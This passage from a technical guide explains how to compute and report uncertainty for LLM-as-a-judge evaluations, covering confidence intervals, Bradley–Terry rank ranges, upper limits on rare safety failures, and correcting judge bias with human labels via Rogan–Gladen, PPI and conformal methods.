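For 19 passes out of 20, this gives 76% to 99%, and for 20 out of 20, 84% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues found that a simple Bayesian interval works about as well. It is calculated by assuming that every pass rate is equally likely, then updating on the results. For 19 out of 20, it also gives 76% to 99%.

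For small sets of related questions, only a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage at every sample size tested. This model requires an assumption about how much the groups are likely to differ, which can't be estimated from the data alone when there are only a few groups.

These simulations used right-or-wrong results, not scores from 1 to 5. A confidence interval for the mean of 100 score differences is usually reliable, but not if 97 of the differences are zero. The result then depends on three questions, and neither the formula nor the bootstrap can account for rare differences missing from the sample.

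### Win rates and Bradley–Terry ratings

For pairwise comparisons, the evaluator can record a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and use the same formula. If model A wins on 50 of 100 questions, ties on 20 and loses on 30, its win rate is 60% and the standard deviation is 0.44, which gives 60% ± 9 points, or 51% to 69%. If the judge compares each pair in both orders, the evaluator first averages the two verdicts into one value per question. Counting the 200 verdicts as separate results would again treat repeated judgments as new questions.

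A Bradley–Terry rating depends on all the comparisons, so a bootstrap must refit the model for every draw. *AmbiHTMLBench* (2026), a benchmark for document parsing, resampled its 1,113 blocks of pages with replacement 2,000 times, refitted the model each time, and took the middle 95% of each system's ratings and ranks as the intervals. These intervals don't account for variation from rerunning the judge or for systematic bias.

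A formula can replace the bootstrap. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), which describes the voting site's methods, uses "sandwich" standard errors. In large samples, these remain valid even when win rates don't follow the Bradley–Terry curve, for example because voters tend to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. In simulations with many votes, they also gave narrower intervals than the bootstrap. LMArena, the company that grew out of the project, has since replaced the bootstrap with closed-form intervals in its ranking software, which contributed to a more than 30-fold speedup.

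This approach suits votes from many users who each ask their own questions. A judge usually compares many pairs of systems on the same questions, so its verdicts are less independent and it is safer to resample whole questions. Only the gaps between ratings have meaning, so the evaluator should also calculate the gap between two systems' ratings within each draw.

Ranks need intervals too. Arena, as LMArena now calls itself, reports a range for each system:

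best rank = 1 + number of systems whose lower limit is above this system's upper limit

worst rank = 1 + number of systems whose upper limit is above this system's lower limit

Suppose three systems have ratings of 1210, 1200 and 1170, each ± 10. The intervals for the top two overlap, so either system could be first, and the one at 1170 is third either way. Comparing intervals like this is conservative for neighbouring systems, because their intervals can overlap even when the difference between them is clear.

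With many systems, some differences will look real by chance. *What Comes Next?* (2026), a benchmark for illustrated and narrated stories, compared 32 combinations of models, which make 496 pairs. If all 32 were equally good, about 25 of the 95% intervals for the difference between two combinations would still exclude zero. In the results, 476 intervals excluded zero, but only 17 of the 31 for pairs next to each other in the ranking did.

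The benchmark also applies Holm's correction, which is stricter when there are more comparisons. The smallest p-value must be below 0.05/496, the next below 0.05/495, and so on until one fails. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluation results, reanalysed a public leaderboard and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring entries were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

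### An interval for each criterion and for the total

With a four-criterion rubric, the evaluator should calculate an interval for each criterion, because the total may not show where the systems differ. In the following invented example, systems A and B answer the same 100 questions, and the differences between their scores have a standard deviation of 1.0 on every criterion. Safety is an override, so it has no weight in the total.

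| Criterion | Weight | Average difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 50% | 0.30 | 0.10 to 0.50 |
| Reasoning clarity | 25% | 0.10 | −0.10 to 0.30 |
| Helpfulness | 25% | 0.10 | −0.10 to 0.30 |
| Total | 100% | 0.20 | 0.03 to 0.37 |

A is probably better on accuracy, but it could be better or worse on the other two criteria. When an evaluator calculates four 95% intervals, the chance that at least one misses its true value can be as high as 20%. Using 98.75% intervals keeps that chance to 5% or less. The interval for accuracy then widens to 0.05–0.55, which is still above zero.

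The halo effect tends to make a judge's scores for different criteria rise and fall together, which widens the interval for the total. The table assumes correlations of 0.6 between the criteria. The variance of the weighted total is then

0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25² + 2 × 0.6 × (0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.25) = 0.75

Treating the criteria as independent leaves out the term with the 0.6 correlation and gives a variance of 0.375. The interval would then be 0.08 to 0.32, which is about 30% too narrow.

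An evaluator doesn't have to estimate these correlations. If the evaluator first calculates the weighted total for each question and applies the ordinary formula to the 100 differences in totals, the result accounts for them. The bootstrap also accounts for them if each draw uses the same questions for every criterion. *What Comes Next?* used this method for a total that combined automatic measures with several judges' scores.

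### Rare safety failures

When no answers fail a safety criterion, as often happens, the usual formula gives a failure rate of 0% ± 0. The evaluator can instead calculate the highest failure rate that would have a 5% chance of producing no failures. If the true rate is p, the chance of no failures in 100 independent answers is (1 − p)^100. This equals 5% when p = 2.95%, so after no failures in 100 answers, the true rate could still be about 3%.

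If a sample of more than 30 answers contains no failures, dividing 3 by the number of answers gives an approximate 95% upper limit on the failure rate. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends this "rule of three" for trials in which no patient had a particular side effect. For 100 answers with no failures, the one-sided limit is 3%, while the two-sided 95% Wilson interval goes up to 3.7%. With one failure in 100 answers, the one-sided limit rises to about 4.7%.

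Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this reasoning to tests with harmful prompts:

| Prompts with no failures | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 520 | 0.57% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% |

Finding no failures in a test can be strong evidence about common failures but almost no evidence about rare ones. Kaur calculates that a system that fails 0.5% of the time is about 14 times as likely to get through 520 prompts without a failure as one that fails 1% of the time. A system that fails 0.05% of the time is only 1.3 times as likely to do so as one that fails 0.1% of the time.

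These limits assume that the prompts are roughly independent. Suppose 100 prompts consist of ten harmful requests, each worded ten ways, and the system always treats all ten wordings of a request alike. Then there are only ten independent tests, and the upper limit is 26%.

The limits apply only to failures that the judge detects. If it detects only half of all failures, a limit of 3% on detected failures means the true rate could be as high as about 6%. The medical guide recommends checking how thorough the search for side effects was before drawing any conclusion from finding none.

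### Narrow intervals around a wrong value

None of these calculations can detect a bias that all the judges share, so an evaluation can produce a narrow interval around a wrong value.

Kargi and Salinas found a bias of this kind in Bradley–Terry ratings from eight judges. The judges ranked 55 models much as human voters did, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.98. But their ratings were wrong by 28 to 63 Elo points on average, because they tended to be too high for strong models and too low for weak ones. Kargi and Salinas attribute this mainly to counting narrow and decisive wins equally.

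A bootstrap repeats that error in every draw, so its intervals don't account for it. Detecting and correcting such errors requires human labels, which the next section covers.

### What published papers disclose

Readers often can't tell whether a paper calculated an interval or what the interval includes. Anand searched for papers from 2024 to 2026 with five fixed queries and found 628. In a random sample of 320 of these, a language model identified 227 that used a judge to compare systems. The model then recorded what each of the 227 disclosed and had to quote a supporting passage for each entry.

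| Information | Share of 227 papers |
|---|---|
| Name of the judge model | 91.2% |
| Number of questions | 70.0% |
| Any measure of uncertainty | 45.8% |
| Exact version of the judge | 38.8% |
| Whether the evaluation was repeated | 19.8% |
| Control for the order of the answers | 15.9% |

A person checked 30 of the papers without seeing the model's entries. The person found that five (16.7%) stated whether they had repeated the evaluation, and the model found six (20.0%). They disagreed on only one paper, but the exact share is still uncertain, with a Wilson interval of 7% to 34% for the person's count. The model's estimate of how many papers give the judge's version is less reliable, because the person counted 73% of the 30 papers as giving it and the model counted 53%.

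The 15.9% for answer order probably makes practice look worse than it is, because it is a share of all 227 papers, including those that scored answers separately and had no order to control.

Anand also collected the improvements that papers claimed. The 17 on MT-Bench had a median of 0.17 points on a scale from 0 to 5, and all were smaller than 0.54, the minimum detectable difference for one judge on the benchmark's 80 questions. That threshold comes from a general rubric and a panel that included weak and old judges, so it is probably too high for some of these papers. Some of the improvements may be real, but one judge's scores on 80 questions are weak evidence for a difference of 0.17.

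### What to report

- The judge's exact version, the full prompt and rubric, and settings such as temperature
- The number of questions, of separate sources behind them, of judges and of runs
- For comparisons, whether the judge saw both orders and how the evaluator counted ties
- The difference between systems with its 95% interval, and whether the interval allows for new runs, new questions or new judges
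- An interval for each criterion as well as the total, with the weights
- The number of safety failures and the upper limit on their rate, even if there were none
- The number of missing or refused verdicts
- How well the judge agreed with people on a sample of the same answers

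## Correcting scores and intervals with human labels

An evaluator can measure a judge's bias by having people grade a sample of the answers the judge graded. The differences between the two sets of grades give a correction for the answers that only the judge graded. The corrected interval is wider than one from the judge's scores alone, because the bias is only estimated from a sample.

### Correcting a pass rate

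A judge that gives pass-or-fail verdicts can fail a good answer or pass a bad one. Sensitivity is the share of good answers that it passes, and specificity is the share of bad answers that it fails. The answers it passes are a mixture of good and bad ones, so

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

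true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80 passes 80% of a system's answers. The true share of good answers is (0.80 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.60 / 0.70 = 0.857. As a check, if 857 of 1,000 answers are good, the judge passes 771 of them and 29 of the 143 bad ones, for a total of 800, or 80%.

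The judge makes this system look worse than it is because most of the system's answers are good and the judge wrongly fails some of them. A system with a true rate of 0.30 would look better than it is, with an observed rate of 0.41. The two systems' true rates differ by 56 points, but their observed rates differ by only 39, or 70% as much. This ratio, 0.70, is the denominator of the formula and is called Youden's J. J is 1 for a perfect judge. A judge with a J of 0 passes good and bad answers equally often, so no formula can recover the true rate from its verdicts.

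### Uncertainty about the judge's error rates

The evaluator has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a limited number of human labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include this uncertainty in the interval. Let p be the observed rate from n answers, θ the corrected rate, q₁ the sensitivity estimated from m₁ good answers, and q₀ the specificity estimated from m₀ bad ones. The standard error is

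√(p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

If the judge graded 1,000 answers in the example above and people labelled 100 good and 100 bad ones, the corrected rate of 0.857 has a standard error of 0.042 and a 95% interval of 0.78 to 0.94. The uncorrected interval, 0.78 to 0.82, does not contain the corrected rate. Lee and colleagues also add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each group of labels and shift the centre slightly, which improves coverage in small samples. Their method gives an interval of 0.78 to 0.95.

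Grading more answers with the judge would barely help. Even with an unlimited number, the margin would shrink only from 0.082 to 0.074, because most of the uncertainty comes from the estimate of sensitivity. Labelling more good answers and fewer bad ones helps more. The approximate rule that Lee and colleagues derived is

m₀ = m₁ × (1/p − 1) × √((1 − q₀) / (1 − q₁))

which here means labelling 148 good answers and 52 bad ones. With the same 200 labels, the margin falls to 0.072. The error rates in the rule are unknown at the start, so the researchers first estimate them from a pilot with, for example, ten answers of each kind. But nobody knows whether an answer is good until someone has labelled it. The rule therefore saves the most when the evaluator can choose from answers that people have already graded.

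Lee and colleagues tested the method in simulations with 1,000 judged answers, 200 human labels, and a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. For most true rates, uncorrected 95% intervals had coverage close to zero, while coverage of the corrected intervals stayed close to 95%. On Chatbot Arena votes, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and human labels for 10% of the comparisons, the corrected intervals for six systems' win rates had 95 to 99% coverage and were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

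The same approach works for a scale with several levels, but it needs a table of how often the judge gives each score to answers at each correct score. In a simulation with six levels, the judge gave too many scores near the middle and put 312 of 1,000 items in a category where 250 belonged. The correction lowered this estimate to 265 but made it about five times as variable. A five-point rubric has 20 separate error rates, so some will be estimated from very few labels unless the evaluator merges rare scores.

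### Correcting an average score

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) avoids estimating error rates. It adds the average gap between human and judge scores to the judge's mean:

corrected mean = judge's mean + average of (human score − judge's score)

Suppose a judge gives 2,000 answers a mean of 4.1, with a standard deviation of 0.9. People and the judge both grade another 100 answers, and the human scores are 0.3 lower on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 for the gap. The corrected mean is 4.1 − 0.3 = 3.8, and the 95% interval is

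3.8 ± 1.96 × √(0.9²/2,000 + 0.8²/100) = 3.8 ± 0.16

or 3.64 to 3.96. The uncorrected interval, 4.06 to 4.14, is four times narrower and misses the corrected mean completely.

PPI can do worse than ignoring the judge. If the gap between human and judge scores varies more than the human scores themselves, the judge adds noise. A tuned version, PPI++, prevents this in large samples by multiplying the judge's contribution by a number λ:

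corrected mean = human mean + λ × (judge's mean on the unlabelled answers − judge's mean on the labelled ones)

Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting λ = 0 uses only the human scores. The best λ is higher when the judge's scores follow the human scores more closely. If the human scores in the example have a standard deviation of 1.0, the best λ is about 0.69, which gives a margin of 0.15, compared with 0.16 for ordinary PPI and 0.20 for the 100 human scores alone.

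Each criterion in a four-criterion rubric needs its own correction, because a judge can score clarity too high and accuracy too low. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes fitting a straight line from judge scores to human scores for each judge and criterion, using 50 to 100 human-rated answers. Unlike adding a constant, the line's slope can correct judge scores that span a narrower range than the human scores.

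### Which correction gives narrower intervals

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared these methods for pass-or-fail verdicts. They proved that in large samples PPI is always at least as precise as the Rogan–Gladen correction, and PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as any standard method can be. The proof assumes that people labelled a random sample of the answers.

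In their simulations, PPI++ intervals were typically 35 to 55% narrower than those from ordinary PPI. When the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals, because the Rogan–Gladen formula divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0.2 here.

The researchers then used human votes from Chatbot Arena comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judged the same pairs of answers, and each method could use the human votes on 10% of the pairs. The table shows the results for 90% intervals over 1,000 random choices of that 10%.

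| Method | Coverage | Average width of the interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | As low as 0% | Not comparable |
| Rogan–Gladen | 100% | 76 to 96 points |
| PPI | Slightly above 90% | 35 to 44 points |
| PPI++ | About 90% | 27 to 30 points |

Without correction, coverage fell to 0% in three of the six combinations of judge and opponent. In another, it was nearly perfect because the judge's errors happened to cancel out. An evaluator without human labels couldn't have told these cases apart.

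The corrected intervals were valid, but at 27 points wide they couldn't show which model is better when the true win rates were between 45% and 52%. Each sample had only 41 to 49 human votes, and the ordinary formula would give intervals about 24 to 26 points wide from those votes alone. The judges therefore seem not to have narrowed the intervals here. Their J was only 0.14 to 0.46, and a better judge or more labels could change this result.

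For scores on a scale, a straight-line correction sometimes gives wider intervals than necessary. For example, if answers that the judge scores 1, 2 and 3 deserve 1, 2 and 9 on the human scale, no straight line fits all three. Chen and colleagues simulated cases like this and found that every correction kept its coverage, but methods that allow a nonlinear relationship gave the narrowest intervals. One such method estimates the average human score separately for each judge score.

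### Setting limits on the error rates

With few labels, estimates of the judge's error rates can be far from the truth. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate a system's failure rate and the judge's error rates together, but keep the error rates within limits based on the labels. For example, if people identified 20 failures and the judge caught 18 of them, the method restricts the judge's detection rate to a 75% credible interval of 78% to 94%. This range contains the rate with 75% probability if every rate was equally likely beforehand. The limits narrow as more labels are collected.

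On toxic comments and unsafe model answers, this lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods such as PPI++, which makes the typical error about 5% smaller. A version that estimates separate error rates for different levels of judge confidence lowered the mean squared error by up to about 30%, which makes the typical error about 16% smaller. The gains were largest with few labels.

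However, the limits bias the estimated failure rate when they exclude the true error rates. Shen and colleagues proved that this bias never disappears if the evaluator fixes the error rates at wrong values in advance. Limits based on the labels should cause less bias as labels accumulate, because they get closer to the true rates, but the proof doesn't cover that case. The researchers measured squared error rather than coverage, so the results support using the method for a single best estimate but not yet for a confidence interval.

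A release decision might depend on whether a failure rate is below a fixed limit. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) found that a test using the judge's estimated error rates beats one using human labels alone only in some cases, typically when the judge catches most failures and raises few false alarms. PPI usually did better than the test using estimated error rates.

### Whether the labelled answers resemble the rest

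PPI assumes that the average gap between human and judge scores is the same on the labelled answers as on the others. The gap can change even when the judge's error rates stay the same. Suppose the labelled answers for the judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80 come from an older test on which only half the answers were good. The judge would pass 55% of them, so the correction would be −5 points. Applying this correction to the new system's observed pass rate of 80% gives 75%, but the true rate is 85.7%.

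The Rogan–Gladen correction still gives 85.7% here, because it requires only that the error rates stay the same. Lee and colleagues chose it for this reason, and in their simulations it stayed unbiased under this kind of change while PPI did not. The correction also fails if the error rates change, for example because the new answers are longer or their mistakes are harder to spot.

The safest choice is to label a random sample of the answers in the current evaluation and use PPI++. Labelling only the answers that look doubtful would distort both corrections, unless the evaluator records each answer's chance of selection and weights the labels accordingly.

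### Whether error rates are the same for every system

Reusing one set of human labels for several systems saves money, but it can make comparisons between them less accurate. Suppose two systems both have a true pass rate of 70%. The judge's sensitivity is 0.90 for both, but its specificity is 0.80 for system A and 0.70 for system B, whose mistakes sound more plausible. The observed pass rates are 69% for A and 72% for B. Correcting both with A's error rates gives 70% and 74.3%, so B's false lead grows from 3 points to 4.3. The correction divides the gap by J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so a J of 0.2 would turn the same 3-point gap into 15 points.

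Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured J separately for two models' answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with known correct answers.

| Subject | Judge | J on Gemma 3 12B's answers | J on Qwen 2.5 7B's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
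| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, both judges were much worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones for Gemma 3 than for Qwen. A comparison corrected with shared error rates ranked the wrong model higher, and its confidence interval excluded the true difference. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system, with a confidence interval for the difference in J. If that interval excludes zero, the systems should not share labels. If it includes zero, there may only be too few labels to detect a difference.

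A judge's error rates can also differ between versions of one system. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, had three judges assess code from 35 submissions built on the same coding agent, where software tests had already determined which solutions worked. Li compared 20 pairs of successive versions. Correcting the new version's result with error rates from the old version raised the average error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Part of that increase comes from dividing noisy estimates by a small J, which would add error even if the judges' error rates were constant. But the judges did treat versions differently, and they accepted more failed solutions from more capable agents. In eight cases, an interval from the judge alone showed an improvement that the tests could not confirm.

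An evaluator who compares two systems should therefore label current answers from both.

### Whether the human labels are right

All these methods assume that human labels are correct. If raters score long answers 0.2 points too high, PPI moves the judge's average to that inflated level, and the interval doesn't account for this bias.

Random mistakes matter less for scores on a scale, where errors that are too high and too low by equal amounts average out and only widen the interval. Mistakes in pass-or-fail labels don't average out when most answers are good, because more good labels than bad ones get flipped. Suppose raters mislabel 10% of answers at random in the earlier example, where the true rate is 85.7%. PPI then gives 78.6%. The Rogan–Gladen correction, with labels from an equal mix of good and bad answers, underestimates both sensitivity and specificity and gives about 95%.

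Double-checking a small set of labels can therefore help more than adding new ones. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or follow a rule for settling disagreements. When experts reasonably disagree, as the law professors did about exam answers, the evaluator first has to decide whether the target is the majority verdict or the average verdict.

### How many labels a judge can save

In the example with PPI++, the 100 human scores were as informative as about 167 would have been without the judge. The limit on this gain depends on the correlation r between the judge's scores and the human ones:

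largest gain = 1 / (1 − r²)

The example has r = 0.65, so 100 labels could never do the work of more than 173, even with unlimited judge calls.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that r² can't exceed 0.5 when the judge is no better than the system it grades. The gain is then at most a factor of two, so the evaluator still needs at least half the labels. The proof has four conditions:

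- Both the true scores and the judge's verdicts are pass or fail.
- People label a random sample of the answers.
- The estimate is unbiased.
- The judge agrees with the true labels at least half the time, but no more often than the system is right.

The limit applies even when the judge agrees with the human labels at a high rate. If a system is right 95% of the time, a judge that passes every answer agrees with the labels 95% of the time but provides no information about which answers are wrong.

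On MT-Bench and on MMLU, an earlier version of that multiple-choice benchmark, the largest possible gain was below two in almost every case and often much smaller. The exception was on MMLU, when leading models judged the far weaker Llama-2-7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts helped a little.

The limit is looser when judging is easier than answering. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the system it judges can reach a factor of four. Giving the judge an official answer could make this possible, since comparing two texts is usually easier than solving the problem. The proof also doesn't cover methods that choose which answers to label. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) presents one such method, whose interval stays valid whenever the evaluator decides to stop.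 The method needed about 870 human labels to estimate, with an interval 10 points wide, how often judges agreed with people on Chatbot Arena. The best competing method needed about 1,100.

The Rogan–Gladen correction can give a less precise estimate than direct human grading. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% for the correction to improve precision. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was on AlpacaEval. The correction also loses precision in the worked example above, where it gives a margin of 0.07 to 0.08. With 200 human labels on randomly chosen answers and no judge, the margin for a true rate of 85.7% would be about 0.05. The correction is most useful when the labels already exist from an earlier evaluation, but the judge's error rates are also most likely to have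 changed in that case.

### Corrections for comparisons between systems

The evaluator can correct the difference between two systems by applying PPI to the score differences on each question. Suppose the judge scores system A 0.20 points above system B on average over 2,000 questions, with a standard deviation of 0.9. People grade both answers on 100 other questions, and the difference they find is on average 0.15 points smaller than the judge's, with a standard deviation of 1.0. The corrected difference is 0.05 ± 0.20, so A's lead may be entirely due to the judge's bias.

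A judge usually saves fewer labels on a difference than on a single pass rate, because two versions of a system tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. Li derived the relation

gain on the difference = gain on one rate × (1 − r) / (1 − e)

where r is the correlation between the two versions' results and e is the correlation between the judge's errors on them. It assumes that the judge treats both versions alike and that their results and the judge's errors vary equally. If the judge makes labels 60% more informative for a single rate, with r = 0.7 and e = 0.2, the gain on the difference is 60% × 0.3 / 0.8, or about 23%. In Li's coding study, adding the judge to 80 labelled tasks made the intervals only 5% narrower, which is worth about nine extra tasks.

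The same corrections can work for pairwise verdicts. For A's win rate over B, sensitivity is the share of comparisons human raters gave to A that the judge also gives to A, and specificity is the same share for B. PPI also handles ties.

When many systems are rated, the correction has to be made inside the ranking model. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) adds the judge's predictions to the equations that estimate the ratings, then uses human votes to remove the judge's bias. The method gives little weight to predictions that don't reduce the uncertainty. Some websites show certain pairs more often than others, so it also weights each vote by the inverse of its pair's chance of appearing. A vote on a pair with a 20% chance gets a weight of five. The method gives each system a range of possible ranks, designed so that all the ranges contain the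 true ranks simultaneously with the stated confidence.

### Intervals for a single score

Sometimes the evaluator wants to know how far the judge's score for one particular answer could be from a human's. A confidence interval for the mean can't answer this, because single scores vary much more than averages. Conformal prediction can, and its simplest version has three steps:

1. People score a sample of answers that the judge has also scored.
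2. The evaluator sorts the distances between the two scores. For a 90% interval with n answers, the one to use is number 0.9 × (n + 1) in the list, rounded up.
3. The interval for a new answer is the judge's score plus or minus that distance.

With 99 labelled answers, the interval uses the 90th smallest distance. If that distance is 1.2 points and the judge gives a new answer a 4, the interval runs from 2.8 to 5.2. On a scale of whole numbers from 1 to 5, it contains the scores 3, 4 and 5.

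The method doesn't assume any shape for the judge's errors, but it requires the new answers to be exchangeable with the labelled ones, meaning that the order in which they appear carries no information. A random sample from the same set satisfies this. The 90% coverage is an average over all answers, so it can be lower for a difficult subgroup.

Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested nine more elaborate versions in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*. These versions use the judge's probability for each score, so they can give wider intervals when the judge is less certain. The table shows results for GPT-4o mini on SummEval news summaries, using the version they found best balanced and rounding the ends of each interval to scores that human raters could give.

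| Criterion | Average width on a 1–5 scale | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Factual consistency | 0.68 | 92% |
| Fluency | 0.91 | 91% |
| Relevance | 1.97 | 93% |
| Coherence | 2.62 | 93% |

An interval for coherence covers about two-thirds of the scale, so a single score is a weak guide to the score a person would have given. The intervals for consistency and fluency are narrow, perhaps partly because the human scores hardly vary. Four sets of reasoning problems had only about 200 answers each, with half used for calibration. On these sets, coverage before rounding was about 85% and the intervals were 1.8 to 3.0 points wide. Coverage improved with more labels.

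The interval's midpoint was also a better estimate of the human score than the judge's own score. For fluency, the average distance from the human score fell from 1.98 points to 0.49. Using midpoints mainly corrected scores that were too high or too low, rather than improving the ranking. On coherence, the midpoints correlated with human scores at 0.51, the same as a simple average over the judge's score probabilities.

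An evaluator can accept the judge's score where the interval is narrow and have people check the answers with wide intervals. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026) extends the method to several judges by building an interval for each and combining them.
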